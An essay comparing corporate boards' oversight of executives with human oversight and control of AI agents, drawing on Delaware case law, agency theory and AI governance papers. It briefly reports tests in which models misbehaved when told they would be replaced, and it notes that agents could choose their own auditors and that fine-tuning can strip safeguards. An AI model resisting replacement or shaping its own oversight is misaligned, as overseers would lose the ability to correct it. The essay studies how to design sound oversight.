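# What corporate boards can and cannot teach about human oversight of AI agents

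## How boards oversee executives and how people oversee AI agents

A company's shareholders elect a board of directors to oversee the executives who run it. In a large public company, most directors work part-time and have careers elsewhere. They read what management sends them, attend meetings and vote. An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions through tools, such as running code or sending messages, with limited human involvement. Its overseers (the people or bodies who check its conduct and can stop or change it) also tend to be part-time, because an agent that needed a person at every step would save little work. Lawyers, economists and AI researchers have noticed the similarity. The board analogy is the claim that the two jobs are similar enough for lessons from either one to apply to the other.

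Boards oversee executives and people oversee AI agents because of what economists call the principal-agent problem, the difficulty of getting someone who acts for you, and knows more than you, to serve your aims. The principal is the person who wants the work done and the agent is the person who does it, a usage much older than AI. A homeowner has this problem with a builder who would like to finish early and use cheaper pipe, because the homeowner can't see inside the wall. The problem requires both a difference in aims and a difference in knowledge. It would disappear if the builder wanted exactly what the homeowner wanted, and mostly disappear if the homeowner could see the pipe and knew plumbing. Companies have a chain of these problems, because shareholders rely on directors, directors on executives, and executives on everyone below them.

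### What a board does, and on how many hours

Most boards of listed American companies have eight to 12 directors and three to four committees (Jones, 2025, *Board Practices and Composition in the Russell 3000 and S&P 500*). The committees do much of the detailed work, on matters such as the audit and nominating new directors, and the full board usually meets a handful of times a year.

The most current figure for directors' hours comes from *Surveys & Benchmarking* by the National Association of Corporate Directors, a membership body. Independent directors in its 2025 survey gave more than 300 hours a year, up from under 250 a decade earlier. The 2024 *Director Pulse Survey* by Spencer Stuart, a firm that recruits directors, reports an average of 242 hours for public companies and 148 for private ones, while an undated edition reports 321 for public companies. Directors report these hours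 themselves, and the undated edition counts preparation and travel to meetings, so directors spend less time examining the company than these totals suggest. At 300 hours a year, a director works about six hours a week, and a board of ten works about as many hours as one and a half full-time employees.

A board can decide very little itself, and the law doesn't expect it to decide more. In *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation*, a well-known Delaware case, the judge observed that most of what a company does never comes before the directors (Allen, 1996). His examples of what a board must authorise were mergers, changes in capital structure, fundamental changes in the business, and the appointment and pay of the chief executive. Even for these decisions, the directors seldom draw up the plan. Executives propose and the board approves or refuses. This is called ratification,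 which means approval of a proposed decision by someone other than its proposer.

Directors can also replace the chief executive, have auditors check what management has told them, and ask executives in person to explain a number. Audits and questions matter a great deal because an outside director (a board member who is not an employee of the company) depends largely on management for information.

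Caremark, the company in Allen's case, illustrates that dependence. It provided health care through about 7,000 employees and ninety branches. Its directors learned about its contracts with doctors from management's reports and from lawyers who advised that the contracts were lawful. In February 1993 its outside auditor, Price Waterhouse, reported no material weaknesses in the company's controls. Later that year the company approved an ethics manual that required employees to report illegal conduct to a confidential hotline. The board was fairly attentive by the standards of the time, but a federal grand jury indicted the company eighteen months after the auditor's report.

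### The duty to have a way of hearing bad news

The indictment charged Caremark with paying a Minneapolis doctor more than $1.1 million, some of it under the guise of research grants and consulting fees, to distribute a growth hormone that Caremark marketed. Federal law forbids health care providers to pay for referrals of patients on Medicare or Medicaid, the public insurance programmes. Caremark eventually pleaded guilty to mail fraud, and its payments to government bodies and private parties came to about $250 million. Shareholders sued the directors for failing to supervise the employees. The two sides settled, and Allen, who presided over Delaware's Court of Chancery, had to decide whether the settlement was fair. (Delaware matters because so many large American companies have their legal home there.)

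In 1963 the Delaware Supreme Court had set a lenient rule that directors with no cause for suspicion need not run "a corporate system of espionage" to find wrongdoing. Allen agreed that directors may assume their employees are honest, but not that they may simply wait. He reasoned that a board cannot oversee anything without timely information, so directors must try in good faith to make sure the company has a reporting system that they judge adequate to bring them the important facts. They can decide how detailed to make it. Allen acknowledged that no such system would prevent every violation or stop people from sometimes misleading the board.

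This duty is hard to breach. Allen wrote that only a sustained or systematic failure of oversight, such as an "utter failure to attempt" to have a reasonable system, would establish the lack of good faith that liability requires. He thought this demanding test benefited shareholders, since qualified people would otherwise be less willing to serve on boards. He also wrote that directors are not liable for a decision a judge considers stupid or worse, if they reached it by a rational process or in a good-faith effort to serve the company. Caremark's directors had plainly tried to have a reasonable system. Allen called the claims against them extremely weak and approved the settlement, though he thought its benefits were very modest. One benefit was a compliance committee of four directors, which had to meet at least four times a year.

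The Delaware Supreme Court's *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) concerned a board that may not have tried to set up a system of oversight. In early 2015, a listeria outbreak at Blue Bell Creameries, one of the largest American ice cream makers, killed three people. The company recalled all its products, stopped production at every plant and laid off over a third of its workforce. A lower court dismissed a shareholder's suit against the directors, but the Supreme Court revived it. Chief Justice Leo Strine wrote that a board must "make a good faith effort—i.e., try" to put a reasonable board-level system in place.

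The shareholder alleged that Blue Bell's directors had no committee on food safety, no regular process for management to inform them of food safety risks, and no schedule for discussing those risks, according to a summary of the ruling on JD Supra, a legal publishing site. Managers had received test reports of listeria in some plants, but the minutes of board meetings record no discussion of them. Blue Bell's nominal compliance with federal rules on food-safety monitoring didn't help the directors, because compliance in the plants did not show that the board itself monitored food safety. At this stage of a lawsuit, the court takes the shareholder's allegations as true, so none of this is a finding of fact.

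Directors can fail the test in two ways, according to Atkins and Lockwood's *Director Independence and Oversight Obligation in Marchand v. Barnhill*. They can utterly fail to set up any reporting system or controls, or they can set one up and then consciously fail to monitor it. The law firm Goodwin's *The Caremark Chimera* (2019) points out that a shareholder who alleges only that the system worked badly will lose. The suit against Boeing's directors after two fatal crashes alleged both kinds of failure. A judge let most of it proceed in 2021, according to A&O Shearman's *Delaware Court Of Chancery Upholds Alleged Safety-Related Caremark Claims* (2021), on allegations that the board had no reporting system of its own for aircraft safety and did not respond adequately to red flags, including press reports about the crashes. Delaware therefore requires directors to try to have a way of hearing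 bad news and not to ignore the news when it arrives, but it doesn't require them to succeed.

*Marchand* also concerned who is fit to oversee whom. One Blue Bell director had spent 28 years at the company and risen to chief financial officer with the support of the founding Kruse family. The family had also led a campaign that raised over $450,000 for a local college, which named a building after him. He had once opposed the chief executive, himself a Kruse, on whether one person should hold that job and also chair the board. According to Atkins and Lockwood, the lower court saw this as a sign of independence. The Supreme Court held that, on the facts in the complaint, he could not impartially decide whether to sue the family.

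### How an AI agent works through a task

An AI agent consists of a language model and some ordinary software around it. The model takes in text and produces text, and it cannot open a file or send an email by itself. The surrounding software, which engineers often call a scaffold, does those things. Suppose a company wants to know why some customers received the same invoice twice, and gives an agent the job of finding the fault and fixing it. The work goes roughly like this:

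1. The scaffold sends the model the task, some standing instructions, and a list of available tools: searching the code, querying the billing database, running tests, sending email.
2. The model produces some reasoning text, its chain of thought, and then a request to use one tool, for instance to search the code for whatever issues invoices.
3. The scaffold checks the request against the permissions that people have set, and carries it out or refuses.
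4. The scaffold adds the result to the text so far and sends all of it back to the model.
5. The model produces the next request, and the loop runs again, perhaps hundreds of times, until the model returns a final answer or the run reaches a limit on time or cost.

People at the company set the task, the tools and the limits, but the model chose each step, including step 40, one request at a time. In some set-ups, an agent can also start other agents and give them parts of the job.

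### Where people can step in

People can first intervene before the run starts. The company can give the agent read-only access to the billing database, a copy of the code instead of the live version, and no email at all. These limits hold without anyone watching, but someone has to think of them in advance. Manheim and Homewood (2025) point out in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* that setting limits in advance works well for something like a fuel injector, whose engineers can describe every relevant situation. It works much less well where the context changes or nobody has narrowed the scope of action, as is the case for most jobs one would want an agent to do.

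A second possibility is for the scaffold to pause before certain actions, such as a change to the live billing code, until a person approves them. This is ratification on a very small scale. It is usually called "human in the loop", a phrase Manheim and Homewood are wary of. They write that a person whose job is to approve whatever the computer has already determined adds a "veneer of human oversight" to an automatic process.

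A person can instead watch the run as it happens and interrupt when something looks wrong. They need enough time to react and enough understanding to recognize a problem. Manheim and Homewood give the example of code. Tests can check an AI system's changes to a complex program, but watching the changes appear achieves little, because even the programmers who maintain such a program often don't understand what a given change will do. The person watching the invoice agent would face the same difficulty.

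After an AI agent finishes a run, reviewers can read the logs of each request and result, whether the next morning or a month later. They will catch a mistake only if they can recognise it from the logs, and catching it helps most when someone can still undo it. A bank can often reverse a fraudulent payment, but a company cannot unsend ten thousand emails that went to the wrong customers. It can still remove the agent's access to email before the next run.

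Retraining is a deeper change. The developer, the organisation that trains the model, adjusts the model's weights to make the unwanted behaviour less likely. Weights are the numbers that are set in training and determine the model's output. Adjusting them affects every run of the new version, including runs for customers who never had the problem. Shutdown, the bluntest of these measures, can mean ending one run, cancelling the agent's passwords or withdrawing the model altogether. It depends on somebody noticing in time that it is necessary.

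### Oversight and control

People tend to call all of this "human oversight". Manheim and Homewood think this is harmful because a company can then claim to have oversight without saying what anyone is able to prevent. They use "control" for operational measures meant to prevent failures before or during a system's operation. They use "oversight" for what people do through policy and governance, or after the event, to detect failures, repair the damage, and give others a reason to prevent the next one. Oversight can prevent a failure only if the overseer has some control to use.

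Under this division, permissions, approval of individual actions and shutdown are control, and reading the logs is oversight. Live monitoring needs both, because watching is oversight and the stop button that lets the watcher intervene is control. Retraining also involves both. The decision to retrain comes out of oversight, while the habits that retraining instils act as control in later runs. Timing alone doesn't determine whether a measure is control or oversight, since Manheim and Homewood count red-teaming (attacking a system before release to find its faults) as oversight.

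The boundary between oversight and control also depends on how one defines the system. Their example is a production line with a human inspector at the end, which one can describe either as an automatic line that a person oversees or as a single system in which the person is one of the controls. They leave that choice to management, but they want it documented, along with an explanation of how the arrangement is supposed to work.

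The distinction comes partly from work on boards. Manheim and Homewood take it from Cullen and Brennan, who in 2017 examined how people use "control", "monitoring" and "oversight" of boards, found the terms used inconsistently, and concluded that a board cannot do all three. Cullen and Brennan borrowed a definition of control as the capacity to "initiate, constrain, circumscribe, or terminate action". A board has that capacity over a merger or a chief executive's job, but hardly ever uses it on routine invoices. So a person who approves an agent's commands one by one is doing something closer to countersigning cheques than to a director's work. A manager at the deployer who reviews the quarter's logs and then decides whether the agent may keep its access to the database is doing something much closer to what directors do.

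### Who plays the board

A company has one board, and everybody knows who is on it. The powers of a board over an AI agent lie with several parties, none of whom the people affected have elected. The developer trains the model and holds its weights. The deployer is the organisation that puts the model to work, often with no access to the weights. Then there is the user who gives the agent a task, and there may be an outside evaluator or a regulator. What each can see and do varies with the product and the contract, but the usual position is something like this:

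| Candidate | Can see | Can do |
|---|---|---|
| User | The result, and whatever steps the product displays | Set the task, allow or refuse single actions, stop the run |
| Deployer | Logs of its users' runs, and the effects on its own systems | Choose the model, set tools and permissions, suspend the agent, change supplier |
| Developer | The weights, the model's internal activity and test results; live use mainly where it runs the model itself | Retrain, restrict or withdraw the model |
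| Outside evaluator or regulator | What the companies hand over or the law compels them to disclose | Test and report; a regulator may also be able to fine, order changes or forbid use |

On the whole, the user resembles a manager handing out work more than a director. The user has the most direct contact with the agent and, like a director, can question it at any time. But users mostly want the job finished, and many of them turned to an agent because they could not do the job themselves. Manheim and Homewood treat understanding as a condition of any meaningful oversight, and they cite ISO 37000, the international standard on the governance of organisations, which requires the same of those who oversee companies. Users may also need overseeing themselves, because someone with direct programming access to a model may be able to replace the standing instructions that keep it from producing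 something harmful.

The deployer's formal powers are the closest to a board's. It chooses the agent, decides what the agent may access, can order an audit and can stop using it. The question from *Marchand* applies to a deployer almost word for word: is there a regular way for news of the agent's failures to reach somebody with the power to act on it? The comparison is weaker when it comes to whom the overseer serves. Directors act on behalf of shareholders, whereas a deployer mostly acts for itself, so it is both shareholder and board, and the customers with the duplicate invoices have no vote. If the deployer is a company, its own board must ensure that the company's internal controls work, and Manheim and Homewood extend that duty to the AI systems the company uses.

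No one can inspect the model more closely than the developer, and only the developer can retrain the original. But the developer also sells the model it would be overseeing. A director with a comparable stake in an executive's reputation would probably struggle to meet *Marchand*'s test of independence, and Manheim and Homewood note that firms have reasons to hide failures, or at least not to look very hard for them. The developer can also lose sight of the model after release. If it publishes the weights for anyone to download, it generally has no oversight of what others do with them, and they can remove its safeguards by fine-tuning the model (training it a little further on their own data).

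Like an outside director, an independent evaluator does not belong to the organisation it examines and relies on that organisation for most of what it learns. But it lacks the director's powers. An evaluator that finds something alarming can usually only report it, which makes its role closer to that of Caremark's auditor than that of Caremark's board. A regulator may have real sanctions, but it is far removed from individual actions such as the invoice agent's step 40, and much of what it knows comes from the developer's own risk assessments. A 2024 draft of the European Union's code of practice for AI models, which Manheim and Homewood quote, had developers assess systemic risks at milestones they set before training. Manheim and Homewood list late detection and irreversible harm as likely ways for supervision by governments and third parties in general to fail.

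## The case that board lessons carry over

The legal scholar Paul Weitzel, in *AI Governance as Corporate Governance* (2024), thinks corporate theorists have spent the last century on what AI researchers call the alignment problem, which is how to get an AI system to act on the goals of its users or of society. Corporate theorists study whether a company serves its owners under the name of agency costs, and whether it serves society under the name of corporate purpose. Weitzel accepts that companies and AI systems differ and that the lessons will need adapting, but he suggests that AI governance "copy some of corporate theory's homework" because it won't have another century to work the problem out.

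Jensen and Meckling set out the standard account of agency costs in 1976. A principal spends money on monitoring the agent, the agent spends money on assuring the principal of its good conduct, and the principal still loses something because the agent's decisions differ from the ones the principal would have made. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), an AI agent wants nothing, whereas an executive may want leisure, perks or a bigger empire. Agency costs remain even without such selfishness, partly because nobody can write down an objective completely, and the agent works from the incomplete version.

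Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, doubt that AI agents have no goals of their own. They cite simulated tests in which models misbehaved after learning they were about to be replaced. If agents do have their own goals, they are more like executives. But the board analogy doesn't depend on this, because an agent that misunderstands its job can lose a principal money, just as one with its own goals can.

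Companies try to align executives through pay, and Rauba and colleagues illustrate this with a gold mine. A worker who makes an effort finds gold two times in three, a worker who shirks finds it one time in three, and the employer sees only whether the worker finds gold. On a flat wage, the worker shirks and the employer can expect $1,000. With a bonus for finding gold, the worker makes the effort and the employer can expect about $1,433 after paying the bonus. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, incentive pay does not work on an AI agent. That seems right for a deployer, who has nothing to offer the agent. A developer has something like a bonus scheme, because it can reward some behaviour in training, but it has to decide what to reward before the agent starts the job.

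The publisher Tim O'Reilly (2023), in *The Alignment Problem Is Not New*, compares the AI system to the whole company rather than to the executive. He borrows the science fiction writer Charlie Stross's description of corporations as "slow AIs", which people have built and told to maximise profit. Executives and directors are supposed to restrain the company, but O'Reilly thinks they often fail because their stock options give them the same goal. The essay argues from examples, such as Purdue Pharma's marketing of OxyContin, and does not measure how much the options matter. But its point about overseers applies directly to AI agents. A manager whose bonus depends on how many invoices the agent clears will be slow to notice that it clears some of them wrongly. O'Reilly also wants governments to require registration of powerful AI models and regular disclosure and auditing, as they do for public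 companies.

### Instructions that cannot cover every case

A principal who could write perfect instructions would not need a board. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2019) begins with that ideal, which economists call a complete contingent contract, an enforceable agreement that fixes the agent's reward for every action in every circumstance. Real contracts fall short because their drafters don't think of everything, thinking of more costs money, and courts can't verify some of the facts that matter.

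Developers face much the same limits when they design a reward function, the rule that scores an AI system's behaviour in training. They fail to foresee some situations and decide that others aren't worth the engineering effort. They also don't know how to express some of what they want as a reward.

Suppose a company tells its invoice agent to refund every customer who paid twice. One customer paid twice on purpose, to cover next month. Another has gone bankrupt, so the refund may belong to its creditors. The instructions cover neither case. A human clerk would probably stop and ask, because the clerk knows something about how businesses behave and what the law might require. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's main point is that human contracts work despite their gaps because law and custom supply the unwritten terms. They want researchers to build AI systems that can draw on the same background.

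People also leave gaps in contracts on purpose. When they expect to learn more later, they may plan to renegotiate, or to let a third party with better information settle the matter. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield find that AI designers face the same choice, since they can specify more of the reward today or wait. Such gaps are the best theoretical reason to think that an AI agent needs something like a board, because somebody has to decide the cases that the instructions don't cover. The deployer would like that to be a person with authority rather than whichever model is running.

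Filling the gaps by measuring more and rewarding what is measured can backfire, according to the same literature. When only some parts of a job are measurable, a strong incentive on those parts draws effort away from the rest. An agent trained to close billing complaints quickly may get worse at finding out whether the customer was right. Economists have shown that weakening the incentive on the measurable task can be better, even when a stronger one is available.

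In one economic model, an agent has less reason to find things out if the principal has both the authority and the information to overrule it, so the principal may do better by staying ignorant. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think this might apply to AI systems that act strategically, though they call such applications speculative.

The law professor Roberto Tallarita's doubts also concern incomplete contracts. His *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance* (2023), written in response to the OpenAI board's brief dismissal of its chief executive, calls the alignment problem "quite similar to the central problem of corporate governance", a line that *Governing AI Agents* (2025) quotes. According to Board Agenda's *Avoiding AI catastrophe is beyond corporate governance* (2023), he also wants more "cognitive distance" on the boards of AI companies, meaning directors who don't see the risks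 the way AI developers do.

But Tallarita doubts that corporate governance can contain a catastrophe. Matteo Gatti explains the reasoning in a 2024 review of the article for Jotwell, an online law journal. Corporate governance deals with the unforeseen by giving somebody residual control, the right to decide whatever the contracts left open. That right is worthless if the company can no longer control the AI system or turn it off. Companies that bind themselves to safety also tend to lose money and staff to companies that don't. Tallarita therefore wants legal controls like those governments apply to nuclear proliferation.

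Gatti adds that board discretion works fairly well for investors partly because executives mostly act in investors' interests before the board does anything. Executives face pressure from lenders, the job market and possible takeovers, and their pay rises with the share price. None of that pressure applies to an AI agent, so its overseer would have to do more of the work that markets do for a board. Tallarita's objection is narrower because it concerns AI systems that nobody can stop, whereas a deployer can still cancel an invoice agent's passwords.

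### Separating proposals from approvals

Corporate theory's most practical idea is about who should do which part of a decision. In *Separation of Ownership and Control*, Fama and Jensen (1983) asked how large companies survive when the people who make the decisions bear little of the gain or loss. They divided a decision into four steps: proposing it, approving it, carrying it out, and measuring the results to reward or penalise the people responsible. The same people usually propose and carry out a decision, because both steps need detailed knowledge that is hard to pass on. Fama and Jensen call these two steps decision management, and they call approving and measuring decision control. They hypothesise that where decision makers don't bear the financial consequences, the organisations that survive assign management and control of the same decision to different people.

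Fama and Jensen make an exception to separating proposals from approval for small firms whose owners make the decisions. The owner has the relevant knowledge and bears the loss, so a second person would add cost but little protection. An AI agent, by contrast, loses nothing when it pays the wrong account. By their reasoning, even a two-person firm should separate its agent's proposals from their approval, just as they expect even small charities to do for important decisions.

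Fama and Jensen observe that corporations, large partnerships, mutual insurers and nonprofits all have some kind of board at the top, with power to hire, fire and ratify. They infer from its survival that the arrangement works. This is weaker evidence than a comparison of similar organisations with and without the separation, and it gives little indication of how much the separation helps.

Suppose a company has an agent that handles suppliers' bills. A bill for $48,000 arrives from a packaging supplier, with a note that the supplier has changed banks. With the steps separated, the payment would go like this:

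1. The agent matches the bill against the order and the delivery record, and proposes to pay $48,000 into the new account.
2. An accountant compares the account number with a list of suppliers that the agent can't edit. The numbers differ, so she rings the supplier on the telephone number in the list.
3. If the supplier confirms the change, she approves the payment and the agent sends it. The payment software accepts only the amount and the account that she approved.
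4. At the end of the month, a colleague compares the bank statement with the approvals and decides whether the agent may go on proposing payments of this size.

If the bill is a forgery, the telephone call saves the company $48,000. It works because the accountant uses information that didn't come from the agent. If she only reads the agent's summary, in which the agent would truthfully report that the bill matches an order and a delivery, she will approve the forgery too, and her signature will add no independent check. The same is true if the agent can edit the list of suppliers. Auditors have a similar rule for people, which Fama and Jensen mention in a footnote: whoever sends out the bills should have no part in receiving or recording customers' payments. An agent that both issued invoices and recorded payments could hide its own mistakes without intending to.

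Separation takes time. If the company receives 400 bills a month and each check takes five minutes, checking them all takes the accountant about 33 hours. Checking only the 40 largest takes a little over three hours, but an error in any of the other 360 goes unnoticed until somebody reads the bank statement. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes this choice in terms of agency costs, with wider permissions for the agent reducing the cost of monitoring but increasing the loss that monitoring fails to prevent.

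Weitzel applied a related idea, multitiered governance from corporate theory, to AI systems. He reports in the article's abstract that it improved control and performance over single-agent systems. The abstract gives no figures and doesn't describe the tasks, the tiers or the single agent, so the result is hard to judge. A system with several tiers usually makes more calls to a model than a single agent does, so it might do better because it gets more attempts. A fair test would give the single agent the same amount of computing. Until someone rules out that explanation, the result is a reason to try the structure but not much evidence that the corporate model caused the improvement.

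### What outsiders can afford to know

Research on boards suggests that whether outside directors are useful depends largely on how hard it is to check what management tells them. An accountant can check a bank account with one telephone call, but an outside director has a much harder time checking management's view of a new drug or an oil field.

Companies in difficulty may respond by appointing more outside directors, which makes outsiders look like a cause of the difficulty. *When are outside directors effective?* (Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas, 2010) avoids this problem, which had troubled earlier studies, by using a change in the law. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required American public companies to have only independent directors on their audit committees, and new stock exchange rules required an independent majority on the whole board. Companies that did not already comply added outsiders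 because of the rules and not because of their own results, so what happened to them afterwards is better evidence of what outsiders do.

Duchin and colleagues' 2007 draft covers 2,897 companies between 1996 and 2005, of which 36 percent did not comply in 2000. It uses stock analysts to estimate how hard a company is for outsiders to understand: how many analysts follow it, how wrong their forecasts of its earnings are, and how much they disagree. On average, adding outsiders neither helped nor hurt. But the average hid two opposite effects:

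| For a one-standard-deviation rise in the share of outside directors | Information cheap | Information costly |
|---|---|---|
| Return on assets (earnings relative to assets) | 1.6 percentage points higher | 2.2 percentage points lower |
| Tobin's Q (market value relative to the book value of assets) | 11 percent higher | 17.8 percent lower |

These figures come from the draft, and the published article reports the same pattern. Duchin and colleagues explain it with a small model. Let C be an outsider's cost of becoming informed, and let Δ(C) be the company's value under an outsider-controlled board minus its value under an insider-controlled one. Δ falls as C rises and reaches zero at some cost C*. The company is worth more under outsiders when C is below C*, because they are less inclined to indulge management, but above C* they know so little that their wrong decisions do more harm than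 their independence does good.

The study measures the quality of directors' monitoring only indirectly, through profits and market value. It also assumes that what confuses a stock analyst confuses a director, even though directors can ask for documents. The difficulty of getting information may not be fixed, either. *Do Independent Directors Cause Improvements in Firm Transparency?* (Armstrong, Core and Guay, 2013) examines whether independent directors make companies more open or just join companies that were already open.

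The lesson assumes that executives know things that are hard for anyone else to learn, partly because the knowledge is detailed and technical and partly because executives choose what to share. *Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom* (Ferreira and Li, 2026) models the consequences of that choice. In the model, chief executives share information partly because they want the board's advice. Once they can get advice privately from an AI system, they share less. Companies respond by making their boards less independent to encourage them to share more, and the chief executive becomes harder to remove.

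An AI agent meets the technical half of this assumption, but it's not clear that it meets the other half. The scaffold records the agent's requests and their results whether or not the agent cooperates, so the deployer doesn't depend on the agent to report them. Understanding the record still takes a lot of work. Rauba and colleagues list several obstacles: an agent that gives work to other agents doesn't automatically see everything they saw, nobody can easily read a model's reasoning off its weights, and an agent may compose its explanation of a decision afterwards. If the lesson holds, adding reviewers who can't follow the logs would help the deployer little and might do harm. A reviewer who doesn't understand the billing system will refuse some correct payments and approve some wrong ones. Spending money on making the logs readable would probably help more.

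### Who chooses the overseer

Duchin and colleagues' model also allows for a chief executive who would rather not have a strict board. The chief executive picks the directors and gets a private benefit, α, from a board of insiders. He will accept outsiders only if the value they add to the company, Δ(C), is greater than α. If outsiders would add 3 and he values a board of insiders at 5, he keeps the insiders and the shareholders miss out on the 3.

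Hermalin and Weisbach published a model of this influence in 1998. As Duchin and colleagues describe it, the board judges the chief executive's quality and decides whether to keep him. Poor results tend to make the board more independent, but a chief executive with good results can get a friendlier board, which will then be slower to notice when the results turn bad. The model has no sample and no measured effect, but it shows that monitoring could weaken this way without anyone breaking a rule.

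Wintoki and Xi (2019), in *Friendly directors and the cost of regulatory compliance*, found that after Sarbanes-Oxley, companies met the new requirements by replacing insiders with outsiders who had social or other ties to management. A study described in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Were Non-Independent Boards Really Captured Before Sarbanes-Oxley?* (2017) mostly supports the view that companies had chosen sensible boards before the law. But it also found that some changes were cosmetic and that a chief executive can find ways to weaken a change he doesn't want. Fama and Jensen were less worried. They thought it natural for managers to nominate outside directors when the system works well, and they expected directors to stay honest to protect their reputations.

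This lesson assumes that an executive prefers lenient supervision and has some say in who provides it. An AI agent that processes invoices usually has no say, because the deployer decides who reads its logs. But if the agent can start other agents, it could assign one to check its work and write that agent's instructions. It would then have in effect chosen its own auditor, even if it wasn't seeking lenient supervision.

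The assumption fits the people around the agent much better. A developer that picks and pays the evaluators of its own model has the same motive and influence as a chief executive, and so does a department head who chooses the reviewers for a system she championed. Good results can also loosen supervision without any bargaining. After six months of correct payments, the accountant's manager may well raise the limit on what the agent can pay without approval, without being asked to.

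### Who finds out about fraud

Even a well-chosen overseer with good information may not be the one who finds the problem. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, examined all the reported frauds in large American companies between 1996 and 2004 and asked who had brought each one to light. In a 2007 version of the study, Dyck and colleagues gave these shares:

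| Who revealed the fraud | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Employees | 19 percent |
| Industry regulators | 16 percent |
| Auditors | 14 percent |
| Media | 14 percent |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | 6 percent |

Before Sarbanes-Oxley, people with an explicit mandate to look for fraud found only 35 percent of the cases. Afterwards they found slightly more than half. These are poor results for people whose job was to find fraud, although the study probably understates their contribution. It can't count frauds that nobody discovered, or frauds that executives didn't attempt because they feared the auditor.

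Dyck and colleagues explain the pattern by access to information and by incentives. Employees see a great deal at work, but they usually gain nothing by reporting fraud and seem to lose by it, according to the conclusion quoted in Business Ethics' *Who Detects Corporate Fraud?* (2010). The exception is fraud against the government, where American law lets a person who brings evidence claim part of the recovered money. The 2007 version of their paper found that these rewards increased detection without increasing frivolous lawsuits.

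This argument assumes that executives can't commit fraud alone. They need people to book the sales, send the letters and move the money, and those people can notice the fraud, may object to it on moral grounds, and sometimes have a financial interest in revealing it. Fama and Jensen make the same point about honest companies, where colleagues can easily learn about each other's work and their careers give them a reason to care how well others do it.

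This assumption holds only partly for AI agents. People outside the company still notice when an agent goes wrong, such as a customer who is billed twice or a supplier who isn't paid. Inside the company, the agent may have no colleagues, or may work only with other agents, which have no career to protect and can't claim a share of recovered money. A company that gives its billing department's work to an agent loses some of the employees best placed to notice something odd, and customers know only about their own bills.

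## The case that AI agents are easier to oversee than executives

Suppose a director suspects that the chief executive bought another company mainly because its founder was a friend. She can ask him whether he would have paid a stranger the same price. He might lie, but even an honest answer would be partly a guess, because he can't go back and make the decision again without the friendship. Optimists about AI agents think overseers can get better answers to such questions from an agent.

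Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination In The Age Of Algorithms*, made this case about algorithms that help decide whom to hire, admit to college or jail before trial. The law often needs to know why an employer turned somebody down, and the employer's own account is poor evidence even when it is sincere. In one experiment they cite, a stranger asked to jump the queue for a photocopier. People agreed 60 percent of the time when the stranger gave no reason, 94 percent when the stranger claimed to be in a rush, and 93 percent when the stranger gave the empty reason "I have to make copies". In another, people were less likely to help someone in need when others were nearby, but insisted afterwards that the others had not influenced them.

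Kleinberg and colleagues concede that an investigator can't tell what an algorithm will do by reading its code and has to run it. But she can run it as often as she likes, and can change one fact about an applicant to see whether the decision changes. With human employers, the nearest equivalent is a study by Bertrand and Mullainathan, who sent employers in Boston and Chicago fictitious CVs that differed only in whether the name sounded white or African-American. The CVs with white-sounding names got 50 percent more calls. This is good evidence that employers discriminated, but it can't establish that a particular employer did so in a particular case.

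The investigator can also examine how developers built the algorithm. A manager can say she hires "good workers" without defining the term, but a developer has to specify whether it means sales, hours or something else. *Algorithms as discrimination detectors* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2020) centres its argument on this need for specificity.

These advantages depend on rules that require people to keep the algorithm and its training data and let investigators use them. Kleinberg and colleagues warn that without such rules, discrimination could become harder to detect than it is now. Changing one fact to see whether the score changes can also mislead. An algorithm that never sees an applicant's sex will give the same score whichever sex the investigator enters, but it may still rely on something that correlates with sex.

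### From one score to many actions

Kleinberg and colleagues wrote about prediction algorithms, which take in a person's details and return a score. They limited their framework to cases where the algorithm and its data are fixed and stored. An AI agent is a harder case because it takes many actions, may act differently on two runs from the same starting point, and changes the systems it works on. In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) call such agents open-ended because the actions they can generate seem to have no definite limit.

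Overseers can still ask the question, but they need more than one run to answer it. Running the same model again from the same or a similar starting point is a rerun, and a rerun with one feature of the situation changed is a counterfactual test. Suppose the invoice agent froze a payment to a foreign supplier that had just changed banks, and the deployer wants to know whether the supplier's country had anything to do with it. The test might go like this:

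1. The deployer retrieves the text that the model received just before it froze the payment.
2. It makes a second version in which the supplier is domestic and everything else is the same.
3. It gives the model each version 50 times and counts how often the model asks to freeze the payment.

If the model does so 45 times for the foreign supplier and 12 times for the domestic one, the supplier's country affected what it did. Nobody could run this test on an accountant, because the accountant would remember the first case and probably guess the purpose of the second.

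To follow the agent beyond the next step, the deployer would also need a copy of the billing system, since it can't pay real suppliers a hundred times. A deployer without access to the weights also depends on the developer to keep the old version of the model running. The test shows only what the model does with that text, which may not predict what the agent does elsewhere.

### Limits that don't rely on good behaviour

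Law professor Deven Desai and computer scientist Mark Riedl, both at Georgia Tech, start from agency law, which governs people who act on someone else's behalf. It disciplines them largely through consequences, so an agent who exceeds his authority may have to pay for the deal himself, lose his pay or owe damages. Desai and Riedl think it is a mistake to treat software the same way, since the threat of a lawsuit doesn't deter it. They use agency law to identify problems and look to software engineering for ways to prevent them.

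Developers have some tools for controlling AI agents that are stronger than the law's tools for controlling human agents. A human agent has a duty to tell the principal what he learns, but he has many chances to break it. Developers can build software that reports automatically, with little room to do otherwise. In *Governing AI Agents*, Noam Kolt stresses that monitoring is costly and that it is hard for people to learn what an agent knows. Desai and Riedl disagree with him because they think software could make both problems smaller than they are between people.

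Desai and Riedl's main example of a limit is the API, or application programming interface, which specifies the requests that one program will accept from another. An agent buying a book has to send the shop's API a request in the right form, with valid payment details. In their scenario, Marla, an absent-minded historian, asks an agent to find works on an obscure theory and forgets to set a maximum price. The agent finds a rare book for $24 million (a book about flies once reached that price on Amazon) and tries to buy it. Her card company declines the payment because it exceeds her credit limit, and the agent reports that it failed.

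The credit limit works even if the agent has badly misunderstood Marla, and the card company that enforces it doesn't answer to the agent. Boards have spending limits for executives too, but the staff who apply them usually report to those executives. This is probably the optimists' best point about control, as distinct from oversight.

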